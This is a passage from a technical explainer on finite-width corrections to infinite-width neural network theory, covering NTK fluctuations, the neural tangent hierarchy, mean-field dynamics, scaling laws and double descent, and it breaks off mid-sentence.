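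All these formulas assume an initial weight variance that keeps the signal at a constant size in the infinite-width limit. Guillen and colleagues prove that the same choice prevents exponential growth or decay in the finite-width statistics of the NTK. In their simulations of ReLU networks of width 200, the average NTK grew linearly over 30 layers when the variance was 2/n and exponentially when it was larger. This variance is worth checking first, because an error in it can have a much larger effect than every correction in 1/n.

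### L/n as the expansion parameter

The exponent 5L/n suggests that a series in 1/n is really a series in L/n. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on work with Boris Hanin, make this the basis of a general method. They expand the distribution of a network's outputs as

p = p₀ + p₁/n + p₂/n² + …

where p₀ is the infinite-width distribution. The coefficients grow with depth, so the size of each term relative to the one before is of order L/n. When L/n is close to zero, p₀ is a decent description. When it is small but not negligible, the first correction should be enough. When it is much larger than 1, every term matters and networks differ wildly between random starts.

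Roberts and Yaida find that the relative variance of the signal size is νL/n to first order, where L is depth, n is width and ν depends on the nonlinearity. The value of ν is 5 for ReLU, 2 for a linear network and 2/3 for tanh and similar functions. A tanh network can therefore be 7.5 times as deep as a ReLU network of the same width and have the same relative variance. Tanh compresses large signals more than small ones, which damps the fluctuations.

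So νL/n needs to be small. They expect the first correction to be accurate for most practical networks, but with ReLU it becomes inaccurate at quite small L/n. For 50 layers of width 500, the first-order relative variance is 0.50, whereas the exact product above gives 0.64. Li and colleagues simulated residual networks of width 100 and also found significant departures from the Gaussian prediction at L/n = 0.1.

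Roberts and Yaida also estimate where a network becomes too deep. They look for the ratio L/n at which two halves of the final layer share the most information before training, and obtain

L/n = 4 / [(20 + 3k) ν]

for k output units. With ten outputs this is 0.016 for ReLU and 0.12 for tanh, or 8 and 60 layers at width 500. An optimum for untrained networks is a weak reason to choose a particular depth. As a warning about where the expansion stops being reliable, it is more useful, and it puts the limit for ReLU well below L/n = 1.

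### Residual branches and reused weights

In a residual network, each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it:

h_{ℓ+1} = γ h_ℓ + ρ · (a random ReLU layer applied to h_ℓ)

The skip connection multiplies the old signal by γ, and the branch multiplies the new contribution by ρ. Li and colleagues find that the main part of the variance of G is

β = 2/n + (L/n) · (5ρ⁴ + 4γ²ρ²) / (γ² + ρ²)²

Setting γ = 0 recovers the plain network, apart from the 2/n from their linear last layer. With γ = ρ, the coefficient of L/n falls from 5 to 2.25, which looks like a clear gain. Roberts and Yaida derive the same coefficient.

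The gain disappears because the skip connection also carries the pattern of active units from one layer to the next. A layer that passes on too little signal therefore tends to be followed by another that does the same, so the random factors are no longer independent. At γ = ρ, Li and colleagues' expression for this effect adds about 3.2 L/n, which brings the total to 5.4 L/n, slightly more than in a plain network. Roberts and Yaida's coefficient omits this effect.

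The larger figure relies on an unproved conjecture about how evenly the signals spread over all directions, but simulations of finite networks support it. They also show that slightly fewer than half of the ReLUs are active. The signal changes less in a layer where the active units are weak, so it stays in such patterns longer. Li and colleagues remove both effects by giving each ReLU a random, fixed sign. At L/n = 1, finite width then inflates the variance of the squared outputs by a factor of about 10, down from about 250.

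Making the branches small limits the growth. With γ = 1 and ρ² = 1/L, the formula gives β ≈ 6/n, and the dependence between layers adds at most about 3/n. Neither grows with depth. This is an extrapolation, since Li and colleagues prove their result for fixed γ and ρ, but Roberts and Yaida reach a similar conclusion. In their calculation, νL/n stays finite at any depth if ρ² shrinks in proportion to n/L. Without any scaling or normalization (γ = ρ = 1), the average squared signal doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers.

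Recurrent networks have the opposite problem. They apply the same weight matrix at every step, so the directions that it happens to amplify gain strength each time. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, solved the linear case hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ exactly for complex normal weights with variance 1/n. If the mean squared signal starts at 1, then after k steps it is

Q_k = n / [(k+1)(k+2)] · [ Π (1 + j/n) − Π (1 − j/n) ]

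where both products run from j = 0 to k + 1. The j-th factor differs from 1 by j/n, and these differences add up to about k²/2n. They therefore become important when k is near √n, whereas a feedforward network reaches the same point at a depth near n. For k = c√n and large n,

Q_k → (2/c²) sinh(c²/2)

In a linear recurrent network of width 10,000, the mean squared signal is 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 10 after 300 and 186 after 400. In a linear feedforward network of the same width with 400 layers, the mean stays at 1 and the signal size varies by only about 29% between random starts. Infinite-width theory makes the same prediction for both networks.

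Gradients backpropagated through the recurrence grow by the same formula, and real weights give a mean squared signal at least as large as complex ones. No theorem yet covers nonlinear recurrences, but in Seleznova's simulations the signal grew even faster with ReLU than in the linear case. The signal stayed near 1 in control networks with a fresh matrix at each step. The √n limit applies to weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. Many recent linear recurrent models use other initializations, so their limit could be different.

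### Two worked examples

In a plain ReLU network with 50 layers of width 500, L/n is 0.1 and the squared signal has a relative standard deviation of 80%, compared with the 4.5% error estimated by the usual rule of thumb, 1/√n. About two thirds of random starts give a value between 0.38 and 1.6 times the infinite-width prediction. The NTK at a single input varies by about 60%, and so does the speed at which the network starts to correct an error on that input under a small learning rate. Reducing the fluctuation in the squared signal to 10% would require a width of 25,000.

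Infinite-width theory therefore describes any one such network poorly. It may still describe the average over many random initializations, because it predicts the means of q_L and Θ(x, x) exactly, although the kernel between different inputs shifts.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and an embedding dimension of D = 12,288. Treating D as the width n gives L/n = 0.0078 and an exponent of 0.039. The plain-network formula then predicts fluctuations of 20% in the squared signal and about 17% in the NTK. The 1/√n rule of thumb would give 0.9%.

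These figures are only a rough guide, because GPT-3 is not a plain network. It has residual connections, and its initialization scales the weights that write to them by one over the square root of the number of residual layers. The small-branch estimate of 9/n, with n = 12,288, gives a fluctuation of about 3% instead of 20%. GPT-3 also normalizes each token's vector before every branch. This removes most of the error in the vector's length, which the plain formula measures, but not errors in the angles between vectors.

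Other features could increase the error. Counting each layer's attention part and MLP separately gives a depth of 192 and raises the plain estimate from 20% to 28%. Each attention head has only 128 dimensions, and 1/128 equals L/n for the entire model, so a single head would contribute as much as all 96 layers together if its width entered the sum as an ordinary layer's does. Averaging over the 96 heads in each layer should reduce this effect, but we can't calculate by how much from a formula for fully connected networks. The error in the overall size of the signal is probably closer to 3% than to 20%, but neither figure is a safe estimate for the attention scores.

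## Calculating the correction during training as a series in 1/width

Those estimates describe an untrained network. During training, the kernel also changes, which affects the output. Near the kernel limit, one can calculate this effect by tracking the kernel, then its rate of change, and so on until the next term is too small to matter. Around a feature-learning limit, the kernel already changes at infinite width, so the calculation has to start from a kernel that changes during training. Both methods give the correction as a series in 1/n.

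### A chain of equations

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in very small steps, each weight θ moves at the rate −Σ_α (∂f(x_α)/∂θ) · e_α. Here e_α = f(x_α) − y_α is the current error on training example x_α, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. By the chain rule, any quantity Q that depends on the weights then changes at the rate

dQ/dt = − Σ_α [ Σ_θ (∂Q/∂θ) · (∂f(x_α)/∂θ) ] · e_α

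If Q is the output f, the square bracket is the NTK. If Q is the NTK, the bracket is a new object with three inputs, whose own rate of change involves an object with four. Write O₁ = f, O₂ = Θ and

O_{r+1}(x₁, …, x_r, x) = Σ_θ (∂O_r(x₁, …, x_r)/∂θ) · (∂f(x)/∂θ)

The whole of training then follows from

df/dt = − Σ_α Θ(·, x_α) e_α
dΘ/dt = − Σ_α O₃(·, ·, x_α) e_α
dO₃/dt = − Σ_α O₄(·, ·, ·, x_α) e_α

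and so on without end. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, and Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, derived this chain at about the same time. It is exact at any width if the nonlinearity is smooth, but an infinite chain is no use for prediction until one can cut it.

### Where to cut the chain

Dyer and Gur-Ari give a counting rule for how the average of such a product shrinks with width. Draw one dot for each factor of f or of its derivatives, and join two dots if they share a derivative that the formula sums over. The average is then at most of order n to the power

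(clusters with an even number of dots) + ½ (clusters with an odd number) − ½ (all dots)

| Quantity averaged over random starts | Clusters | Largest possible order |
|---|---|---|
| Θ | one of 2 | 1 |
| O₃ · f | one of 3, one of 1 | 1/n |
| O₄ | one of 4 | 1/n |
| O₅ · f | one of 5, one of 1 | 1/n² |
| O₆ | one of 6 | 1/n² |

O₃ appears together with f because the kernel's rate of change is O₃ times the error. O₅ is of order 1/n², so to first order in 1/n, O₄ stays at its initial value and the chain of equations ends there.

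The rule is a conjecture, but Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for linear networks of any depth, for networks with one smooth hidden layer, and for ReLU networks when all inputs are equal. Kyle Aitken and Guy Gur-Ari later extended the proof to deep networks with polynomial nonlinearities. In simulations with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, a product that enters the kernel's rate of change shrank as a power of 1/width. The exponents were 0.98 for linear networks, 1.03 for ReLU and 1.01 for tanh, close to the predicted value of 1.

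For deep networks with smooth nonlinearities, Huang and Yau proved that the NTK's rate of change is at most of order (1 + t)/n, up to logarithms, where t is training time and n is width. Earlier proofs had shown only that the total change is at most of order 1/√n, although experiments had suggested 1/n.

With O₄ constant, two integrations give the first change of the kernel:

Θ₁(x, z; t) = − ∫₀ᵗ Σ_α O₃(x, z, x_α) e_α(u) du + ∫₀ᵗ ∫₀ᵘ Σ_αβ O₄(x, z, x_α, x_β) e_α(u) e_β(v) dv du

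O₃ and O₄ take their values at the start of training, and the errors follow the fixed-kernel solution e(u) = exp(−Θ₀u)(f₀ − y). Putting Θ₀ + Θ₁ back into the equation for the output gives, on the training examples,

f(t) = y + exp(−Θ₀t) · [ 1 − ∫₀ᵗ exp(Θ₀u) Θ₁(u) exp(−Θ₀u) du ] · (f₀ − y)

Because the errors decay, Θ₁ settles to a constant. Late training therefore looks like kernel training again, but with the kernel Θ₀ + Θ₁(∞), which now depends on the data.

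Dyer and Gur-Ari compared these formulas with single training runs on two classes of MNIST, with ten images per class. For smooth nonlinearities, the predicted paths of the output and of one kernel entry matched the measured ones closely in wide networks and reasonably well at modest widths. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy, so the formulas held for a complete training run, though on a very easy task.

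The dataset was kept small because O₄ has one entry for every ordered choice of four training examples, repeats included. That makes 160,000 entries for 20 images and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Calculating the tensors' averages avoids measuring them on each network. The diagrams of Guillen and colleagues reproduce layer-by-layer formulas for the second and third derivatives of the network that enter O₃ and O₄. So far the diagrams apply only to fully connected networks, and they give averages, not the values in a particular network.

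### A two-layer linear network on one example

In the simplest network, one can see the whole chain at once. Take a single input equal to 1, a target y and the output f = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, with all weights starting as standard normal draws. Differentiating gives

Θ = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²), O₃ = 4f/n, O₄ = 4Θ/n, O₅ = 16f/n², O₆ = 16Θ/n²

which shows the pattern of the counting rule. The chain also closes on itself, because O₃ is just a multiple of f:

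df/dt = −Θ (f − y), dΘ/dt = −(4/n) f (f − y)

It follows that Θ² − 4f²/n never changes during training. When the network has fitted its target, f = y, so the final kernel is

Θ_end = √( Θ₀² + 4(y² − f₀²)/n )

To first order in 1/n, and with Θ₀ at its average value of 2, this is 2 + (y² − f₀²)/n. The general formula for Θ₁ gives the same answer.

| Target y | Exact final kernel | First-order prediction |
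|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 2.99 |
| 30 | 6.32 | 10.99 |

The table is for n = 100 and f₀ = 1. At y = 10 the first-order formula overestimates the kernel's change by about a fifth, and at y = 30 by a factor of two. The series works only if y²/n is small, so its accuracy depends on both the width and how far the output must move.

### Random start, drift and step size

Dyer and Gur-Ari list three ways in which a finite network departs from the kernel limit. Its initial kernel is random, its kernel drifts during training, and real training takes steps of finite size. The earlier L/n estimates covered the size of the randomness before training. If the network already exists, the simplest way to account for this randomness is to compute Θ₀ from its actual weights and use it in place of Θ_∞, as the formulas above do.

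A finite learning rate η adds terms that gradient flow leaves out. In the two-layer example, one step changes the output and the kernel by

f_new − f = −ηΘe + (η²/n) f e²
Θ_new − Θ = −(4η/n) f e + (η²/n) e² Θ

with e = f − y. The extra terms carry a factor of 1/n, so they vanish in the kernel limit even when the learning rate does not. In deeper networks the η² and η³ terms in the output both contribute at order 1/n, and the η⁴ term at order 1/n².

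At n = 100, with f₀ = 1, y = 3 and η = 0.25, a quarter of the largest stable learning rate in the kernel limit, the three effects on a kernel of about 2 are:

| Source | Effect on the final kernel | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial kernel | ± 0.20 before training | compute Θ₀ from the actual weights |
| Drift in very small steps | + 0.078 | include O₃ and O₄ |
| Steps of finite size | − 0.006 | include the η² terms |

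In a single network, random initialization is the largest source of deviation from Θ_∞. Averaging over many initializations leaves the kernel's drift during training as the main correction. Comparing one trained network with Θ_∞ measures both effects together, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned features.

### The loss gap in convolutional networks

*Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (Andreassen and Dyer, 2020) extends the counting rule to networks with convolutions, skip connections and global average pooling. The argument is easiest for linear networks. A convolution sums contributions from a fixed number of filter positions, so a linear convolutional network is a sum of fully connected networks, and the number of terms does not grow with the number of channels n.

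If the output is f = f⁽⁰⁾ + f⁽¹⁾/n + …, where f⁽⁰⁾ is the output of the fixed-kernel model, the test loss is

loss(f) = loss(f⁽⁰⁾) + (1/n) Σ (f⁽⁰⁾ − y) f⁽¹⁾ + …

with the sum running over the test examples. The gap should therefore shrink as 1/n. Its sign depends on whether the correction f⁽¹⁾ points towards the targets or away from them, and nothing in the expansion fixes that.

They tested this on a tanh network with four convolutional layers, trained to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class. They averaged the loss over 60 runs and compared it with the loss of the linear model, whose kernel stays fixed. The real network had a lower test loss than the linear model after 280 steps and a higher one after 10,000 steps, well into overfitting. The gap scaled as 1/width at both times.

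This is good evidence for the scaling, although 200 training images are very few. It also means that the claim "finite networks outperform their kernels" needs to specify when training stops. The network and its kernel reach their best accuracy at different times, so comparing them at the same step can give a different result from comparing each at its best.

### What changes when features move in the limit

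In the two-layer example, change the output to f = (1/(γn)) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ and multiply the learning rate by γ²n. If γ stays fixed as n grows, this is the mean-field form of μP for one hidden layer. With Θ redefined to include the new learning-rate factor, the equations keep their shape and γ² replaces 1/n:

df/dt = −Θ (f − y), dΘ/dt = −4γ² f (f − y)

The number γ measures the strength of feature learning, often called richness, and setting γ = 1/√n recovers the NTK parameterization. The drift and the finite-step terms, which become η²γ² f e² and η²γ² e² Θ, are now part of the limit rather than corrections to it. In this example, the only remaining finite-width correction comes from the random start.

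Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field Neural Networks*, carried out the corresponding calculation for deep nonlinear networks. Their starting point is dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics for large systems of interacting parts. It keeps track of a few averages in place of the individual weights. For each layer ℓ, these include

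Φ_ℓ(x, z; t, s) = (1/n) φ(h_ℓ(x, t)) · φ(h_ℓ(z, s))
G_ℓ(x, z; t, s) = (1/n) g_ℓ(x, t) · g_ℓ(z, s)

where h_ℓ(x, t) is the vector of inputs to the layer's units at training time t, and g_ℓ is the rescaled gradient of the output with respect to h_ℓ. Φ compares the network's features for two inputs at two times, and G does the same for its gradients. Together with the outputs, they determine the NTK at every moment.

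At infinite width, the kernels Φ and G determine the random process that each unit follows, and averaging over that process must give back the same kernels. Solving the theory means finding kernels that satisfy this condition throughout training.

At finite width, the averages fluctuate around these limits. Collect all the tracked quantities into one long vector q and write δq for its deviation from the limit. To leading order

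δq = ξ + M δq, so δq = (1 − M)⁻¹ ξ

Here ξ is the sampling noise from averaging over only n units, and M records how a disturbance in one quantity affects the others, through later layers and later times. If the covariance of ξ is U/n, the covariance of q is

(1/n) (1 − M)⁻¹ U (1 − M)⁻ᵀ

For a two-layer network with one training example, and leaving aside the random initial output, the equations are short enough to read:

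δe(t) = − ∫₀ᵗ [ Θ(s) δe(s) + e(s) δΘ(s) ] ds
δΘ(t) = ξ(t) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t, s) δe(s) ds

The response R(t, s) is the change in the kernel at time t due to a small change in the error at an earlier time s. An unusually large kernel speeds up learning, which shrinks the error, and the smaller error changes how much the kernel grows.

The lazy limit, γ → 0, removes this feedback. R is zero, ξ stays constant, and for a kernel with mean λ and variance κ/n the solution is

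variance of e(t) = (κ/n) · e₀² t² exp(−2λt)

The variance peaks at t = 1/λ and then falls as the network fits its target. In the two-layer linear example, where κ = 4 and λ = 2, the peak standard deviation is 3.7% of the initial error at n = 100. With several examples, the random part of the kernel also mixes its eigenvectors, so error along one eigenvector spreads to others. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the general lazy formula on 500 two-layer ReLU networks of width 100 with ten training examples, and it matched the size and timing of the fluctuations.

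### Stronger feature learning, less relative noise

With γ above zero, the two-layer linear example again has an exact answer. The final kernel is √(Θ₀² − 4γ²f₀² + 4γ²y²), which at infinite width equals 2√(1 + γ²y²). Expanding around that value gives a relative standard deviation of

(1/√n) / (1 + γ²y²)

| γy | Final kernel at infinite width | Standard deviation at n = 100 | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
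| 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 2 | 4.47 | 0.09 | 2% |
| 3 | 6.32 | 0.06 | 1% |

The reason is a kind of negative feedback. A network that starts with a large kernel fits the target sooner, so its kernel has less time to grow, while a kernel that starts small grows more and partly catches up.

Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same effect in nonlinear networks when they trained 1,000 two-layer tanh networks of width 256 on a single example. The kernel's variance rose briefly and then fell below its initial level. With larger γ, the variance of the training error peaked earlier and lower, and the final predictions on a test input varied less. The sampling noise U grew with γ, so the lower variance came entirely from the feedback over time.

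Depth complicates this, because in a four-layer linear network the kernels' variance built up from layer to layer, and stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error. But the kernel's mean grew faster than its fluctuations, so the signal-to-noise ratio still improved. That calculation covers only linear networks on very simple data. The evidence from a realistic task is more limited but agrees with it. Convolutional networks with 64 channels gave less variable outputs on CIFAR-10 when γ was larger.

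A network that learns features strongly may therefore be far from the kernel limit and close to its own feature-learning limit.

Infinite-width theory can describe training at the edge of stability, where the sharpness rises to about 2/η and hovers there, in at least one simple case. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained two-layer linear networks of width 500 with a large learning rate, and the infinite-width equations reproduced the rise and oscillation of the kernel. The variance between random initializations could even fall during training. The discrete equations are exact at every width in this example, so the oscillation itself cannot be a finite-width effect. Deep networks on real data might behave differently.

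### Narrow networks train more slowly

Reducing the variance removes only part of the correction. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a six-layer convolutional ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at several widths, with γ = 0.2 and eight random initializations per width. Averaging the outputs of the eight networks should remove about seven eighths of the variance over initializations, but the narrow ensembles still had higher training and test error than the wide ones at the same step.

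They fitted each ensemble's training loss with C exp(−R_n t), where R_n is the training rate at width n. The rate fell as the network narrowed. The drop was proportional to 1/n for wide networks, with a visible 1/n² term at around 100 channels and below. After they rescaled the time axis by R_n, the ensembles' training curves overlapped, so over this range finite width mainly slowed the average training curve.

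They attribute the delay to a 1/n shift in the average NTK. Some of the delay could occur without any shift, because random variation between kernels also slows the average decay of the error. Their experiment does not separate the two contributions.

The delay affects any comparison between widths. In this experiment, the wider networks had more variable outputs at a fixed training step, because they had learned more, but less variable outputs at equal ensemble training accuracy. Comparing widths after the same number of steps could therefore give the wrong sign for the effect, so it is better to match training loss.

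### Where the series fails

Long training is the best-understood problem. Huang and Yau bound the error from keeping r levels of the chain, and at large t each further level multiplies the bound by roughly t/√n. Extra terms therefore help only while t is well below √n, which is 100 for n = 10,000, in units where the loss is an average over the training examples. Their theorem covers a full run to convergence only if n is at least of order (S/λ)³, where S is the number of examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 examples with λ = 1 would need a width of a million. These are sufficient conditions, and the MNIST experiments worked at much smaller widths, but the theorem does not justify using the series for a long run on a real dataset.

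Simulations also show failures late in training. In networks with global average pooling, Andreassen and Dyer saw the NTK change abruptly and then oscillate rapidly, with spikes in the loss. At width 128 with three hidden layers, this began after about 250 steps. It began later in wider networks and at lower learning rates, and earlier in deeper networks. Andreassen and Dyer had to choose settings that avoided this behavior to observe the 1/n scaling.

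A hard task can make the correction large at any training time, as a large target did in the two-layer example. In the general formula, the change in the kernel also contains factors of 1/λ for each eigenvalue λ of the kernel matrix. A target along directions that the initial kernel learns slowly can therefore make the correction large even in a wide network, unless O₃ and O₄ are also small there. Expanding around the feature-learning limit avoids the problem of a moving kernel, but higher-order terms can still matter. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's CIFAR-10 experiments, the 1/n² term in the training rate was much less visible with a smaller subset of the images.

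Their equations are also impractical for large networks. They require inverting a matrix whose number of entries grows as T⁴S⁴, where T is the number of training steps and S is the number of examples. Ten examples and 100 steps already give 10¹² entries, or 4 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. For a real ResNet, one can use only the form of the theory's prediction, which is the infinite-width limit plus a constant divided by the width n, and fit the constant to experiments.

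That form needs checking as well. For the change in the NTK of various convolutional networks, Andreassen and Dyer fitted exponents between 0.71 and 1.15, where 1/n scaling would give 1. Narrow networks explain some of the spread, but the 0.71 came from a network with max pooling at widths of 512 to 4,096. Their conjecture does not cover max pooling. With an exponent of 0.71, making a network eight times as wide reduces the change by a factor of 4.4, compared with 8 under 1/n scaling.

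## Allowing for the number of training examples and the input dimension

The series in 1/n assumes a fixed training set as the width n grows, and its closest experimental checks used 10 or 20 examples. In practice, people pick a width and then train on as much data as they can get. A network can be close to its infinite-width limit when trained on 100 examples but far from it when trained on 50,000.

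The simplest reason is that extra data lowers the infinite network's error but may leave the random error from finite width where it was. Suppose the test error is roughly

error ≈ A · S^(−β) + c/n

where S is the number of training examples, and A, β and c depend on the task and the architecture. With few examples, the first term hides the second. The two are equal at S = (An/c)^(1/β), and beyond that point the width is what holds the network back. With A = c = 1:

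| β | Crossover at n = 1,000 | Effect of quadrupling the width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 examples | × 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | × 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 million | × 16 |
| 0.25 | 1 trillion | × 256 |

As the training set grows, the effects of finite width appear soonest on the tasks that the infinite-width network learns fastest. On a hard task, the infinite-width network's error can stay larger than the 1/n term for any realistic amount of data.

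### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

The two terms correspond to two kinds of scaling defined in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021). In variance-limited scaling, either width or the amount of data stays fixed while the other grows, and the loss approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1. In resolution-limited scaling, one of the two is effectively infinite, and the loss falls as a power of the other, typically with an exponent between 0 and 1.

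| What grows | What is fixed | What shrinks | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| width n | S | loss minus its infinite-width value | 1 |
| examples S | n | loss minus its infinite-data value | 1 |
| examples S | n, effectively infinite | the loss | depends on the data |
| number of parameters | S, effectively infinite | the loss | depends on the data |

The exponent of 1 requires only a smooth limit and fluctuations whose variance shrinks as 1/n or 1/S, so it should be the same for every dataset and architecture that meets those conditions.

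To derive the other exponent, Bahri and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, where k is usually much smaller than the input dimension d. The distance from a test point to the nearest training point then shrinks as S^(−1/k), so halving it takes 2^k times as many examples. If the network interpolates smoothly between training points, the loss is a power of this distance. For a piecewise linear fit and a loss like squared error, the power is generally at least 4, which gives an exponent of about 4/k. With k = 10, halving the loss would take 5.7 times as much data. Networks trained to imitate another network followed the 4/k rule, but the relationship was less clear on standard image datasets.

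Kernel theory gives another way to estimate the exponent. In the linear models that Bahri and colleagues solve, if the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel falls as i^(−(1+β)), the loss falls as S^(−β). A few hundred examples may be enough to estimate how fast the eigenvalues fall. But the result assumes that the target is spread generically over the kernel's features, and a real target may align with a few of them.

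*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) cautions against reading "resolution-limited" and "variance-limited" as two separate regimes. In the linear models it treats, one quantity is always the bottleneck and has a resolution-limited exponent, while the other quantities have variance-limited exponents. The exponent therefore helps identify the bottleneck. If the gap to the infinite-width loss shrinks as 1/n, something other than width is the bottleneck, most likely data.

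The diagnostic should use the gap between the loss and its limit, not the raw loss. Nikolaou and colleagues set out to study variance-limited scaling but found test-loss exponents near 0.5. This may be because fitting a power law to a loss with a nonzero limit gives too small an exponent, even when the gap shrinks as 1/n.

### When finite networks fall behind

The 1/n law gives the gap at a fixed S, but not how much data it takes for the gap to matter. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) studied that question in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*. Their main experiments used three-layer ReLU networks with widths from 30 to 2,150 and training sets of 30 to 10,000 examples. The inputs had 10 dimensions, and the target was a polynomial of the input's component along one direction. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for every combination of 20 datasets and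 20 random initializations.

Lazy networks always had higher test error than the infinite-width kernel, and averaging 20 of them removed most of the difference. To locate the transition, Atanasov and colleagues defined S_1/2 as the number of examples at which variance over initializations makes up half the test error. S_1/2 grew roughly as √n, where n is the width, so making a network 100 times wider raised it only about tenfold.

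The square root is specific to this task. The polynomial is an eigenfunction of the infinite-width kernel, so the infinite-width network's error falls unusually fast, as S^(−2). The kernel's variance is of order 1/n, so the error and the variance are comparable when S is of order √n, as in the first row of the table above. For a task whose error falls as S^(−β), Atanasov and colleagues expect the transition near S = n^(1/β). For image or language data, β is usually much smaller than 2, so the √n rule is a poor guide.

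Strengthening feature learning by lowering the output multiplier α reduced the test error on both sides of the transition and moved the transition to larger S. Over a middle range of S, networks with strong feature learning had lower error than the infinite-width NTK. With enough data, they too had higher error than the NTK, and averaging over initializations then reduced their error as well.

Whatever the value of α, kernel regression with each network's final NTK closely reproduced that network's test error, so random differences between final kernels account for the variance. Feature learning strengthens the part of the kernel aligned with the target, which is much the same for every initialization, so the random part matters less. A simple model with a strengthened target direction reproduced the lower errors and the √n transition, but not the slopes of the learning curves.

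They also compared two ways of averaging an ensemble of lazy networks of width 100 learning a linear target. Regression with the average kernel gave a lower error than averaging the networks' outputs. The output depends on the inverse of the kernel, so noise in the kernel also shifts the average output, which adds to the narrow-width bias.

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for a realistic network by training Wide ResNets of width 64 to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, using 512 to 32,768 images. Lazy networks again had higher error at every S and gained more from averaging, and the laziest became variance-limited first. But with enough images, the variance of the networks with strong feature learning began to fall. More data therefore does not always make a given width more limiting, at least in runs like these, which pass over each image well over 100 times.

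### How more data adds to the error

The formula at the start of this section treats c as a constant, but Bordelon and Pehlevan give an example in which it grows with S. They train a two-layer linear network on S orthogonal inputs of equal length and keep the total size of the targets fixed. At infinite width, the vector of errors on the S examples shrinks but always points along the targets. At finite width, the kernel has random entries of size 1/√n between different examples, so correcting the output on one example disturbs the others and creates errors in the S − 1 directions perpendicular to the targets. The error in each direction has a variance of order 1/n, and these variances sum to order S/n.

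In the lazy limit, a short expansion gives the size. With the output set to zero at the start, the average squared training error is the infinite-width value multiplied by

1 + 2t² (S + 3)/n

to first order, where t is training time. Take t = 1/2, when the infinite network has cut its error by a factor of e. At n = 1,000 the increase is 0.2% for one example and 5% for 100. For S = n the formula gives 50%, whereas the exact value for large networks is 42%. Bordelon and Pehlevan likewise found that their first-order theory became inaccurate as S approached n.

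They attribute the growth with S to variance and put the bias correction at order 1/n. In the lazy expansion, however, half of the S/n term comes from a slower average decay, which averaging the outputs of many networks would not remove. Stronger feature learning reduced the variance here too.

When every training step uses fresh examples and the inputs are random with no structure, Bordelon and Pehlevan find the same fluctuations with the input dimension d in place of S, so the variance is of order d/n however long the data stream is. This matters for language models, which often see most of their data only once. In the GPT-style run described earlier, S/n is 490 million and d/n is 8. Neither ratio is small, and text is highly structured, but S/n may greatly overstate the fluctuations.

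### Double descent in width

When S is comparable to n, a series in S/n is not much use. The alternative is a proportional limit, in which the width, the number of training examples and often the input dimension go to infinity together at fixed ratios. The results then depend on these ratios, which don't have to be small.

*The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) solves such a limit for a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values and whose output weights are trained with a ridge penalty. The formula for the test error depends on n/d and S/d and requires solving two coupled equations. Simulations at finite size match it very well.

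With S fixed and almost no ridge penalty, the test error first falls as the width n grows, then rises to a sharp peak at n = S, and then keeps falling, a pattern called double descent. At n = S the network has just enough output weights to fit every example, so there is essentially one solution. That solution usually needs very large weights, whose contributions cancel on the training inputs but not on other inputs. Wider networks have many solutions, and the one with the smallest weights predicts much better on new inputs. The peak appears even when the labels contain no noise, but a well-chosen ridge penalty removes it.

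A 1/n correction is useless near the peak. A curve fitted to networks with n much larger than S does not predict what happens at n = S, so one should not extrapolate it to narrow networks without checking the width at which they stop being able to fit the data.

That point need not be n = S when the hidden weights also train. A fully connected network has roughly L·n² weights, so at depth L = 18 the number of weights matches 50,000 training examples at a width of only about 53. This estimate is crude because the position of any peak also depends on the labels and the length of training.

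Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, show that training every layer can remove the peak in test error as width varies. They study Bayesian networks, which start from normally distributed weights and keep the whole distribution of weights that fit the data exactly, rather than one trained solution. The output weights alone can fit the data when S is below n, but the hidden weights must also adapt when S is above n. Because a deep linear network can fit the data at any width as long as S is less than d, nothing diverges at n = S, and the test error either only rises or only falls as the width grows.

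The direction depends on the task, through a number r. Let θ* be the smallest weight vector of a plain linear model that fits the training data, and define r = (d/S)·‖θ*‖². A value of 1 means that the targets are as large as the initial weights lead one to expect. For one hidden layer with initial variance 1/fan-in, finite width multiplies the variance of the predictions by u, where

1 − u = (S/n)(1 − r/u)

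At infinite width u is 1, and at S = n it is √r. A network with as many hidden units as examples therefore has twice the infinite-width variance if r = 4, and half if r = 1/4. Wider networks are thus better when r is above 1 and worse when it is below 1.

### Depth times data over width

Depth makes these effects larger. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, solve the same kind of Bayesian linear network for any depth, width, dataset size and input dimension. When L and S are both large but much smaller than n, they find that the network's predictions depend on the three only through

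Λ = L · S/n

Here L counts hidden layers, and S/d stays fixed below 1. The prediction for a new input is normally distributed. Its mean is the same as at infinite width, and its variance is the infinite-width variance multiplied by

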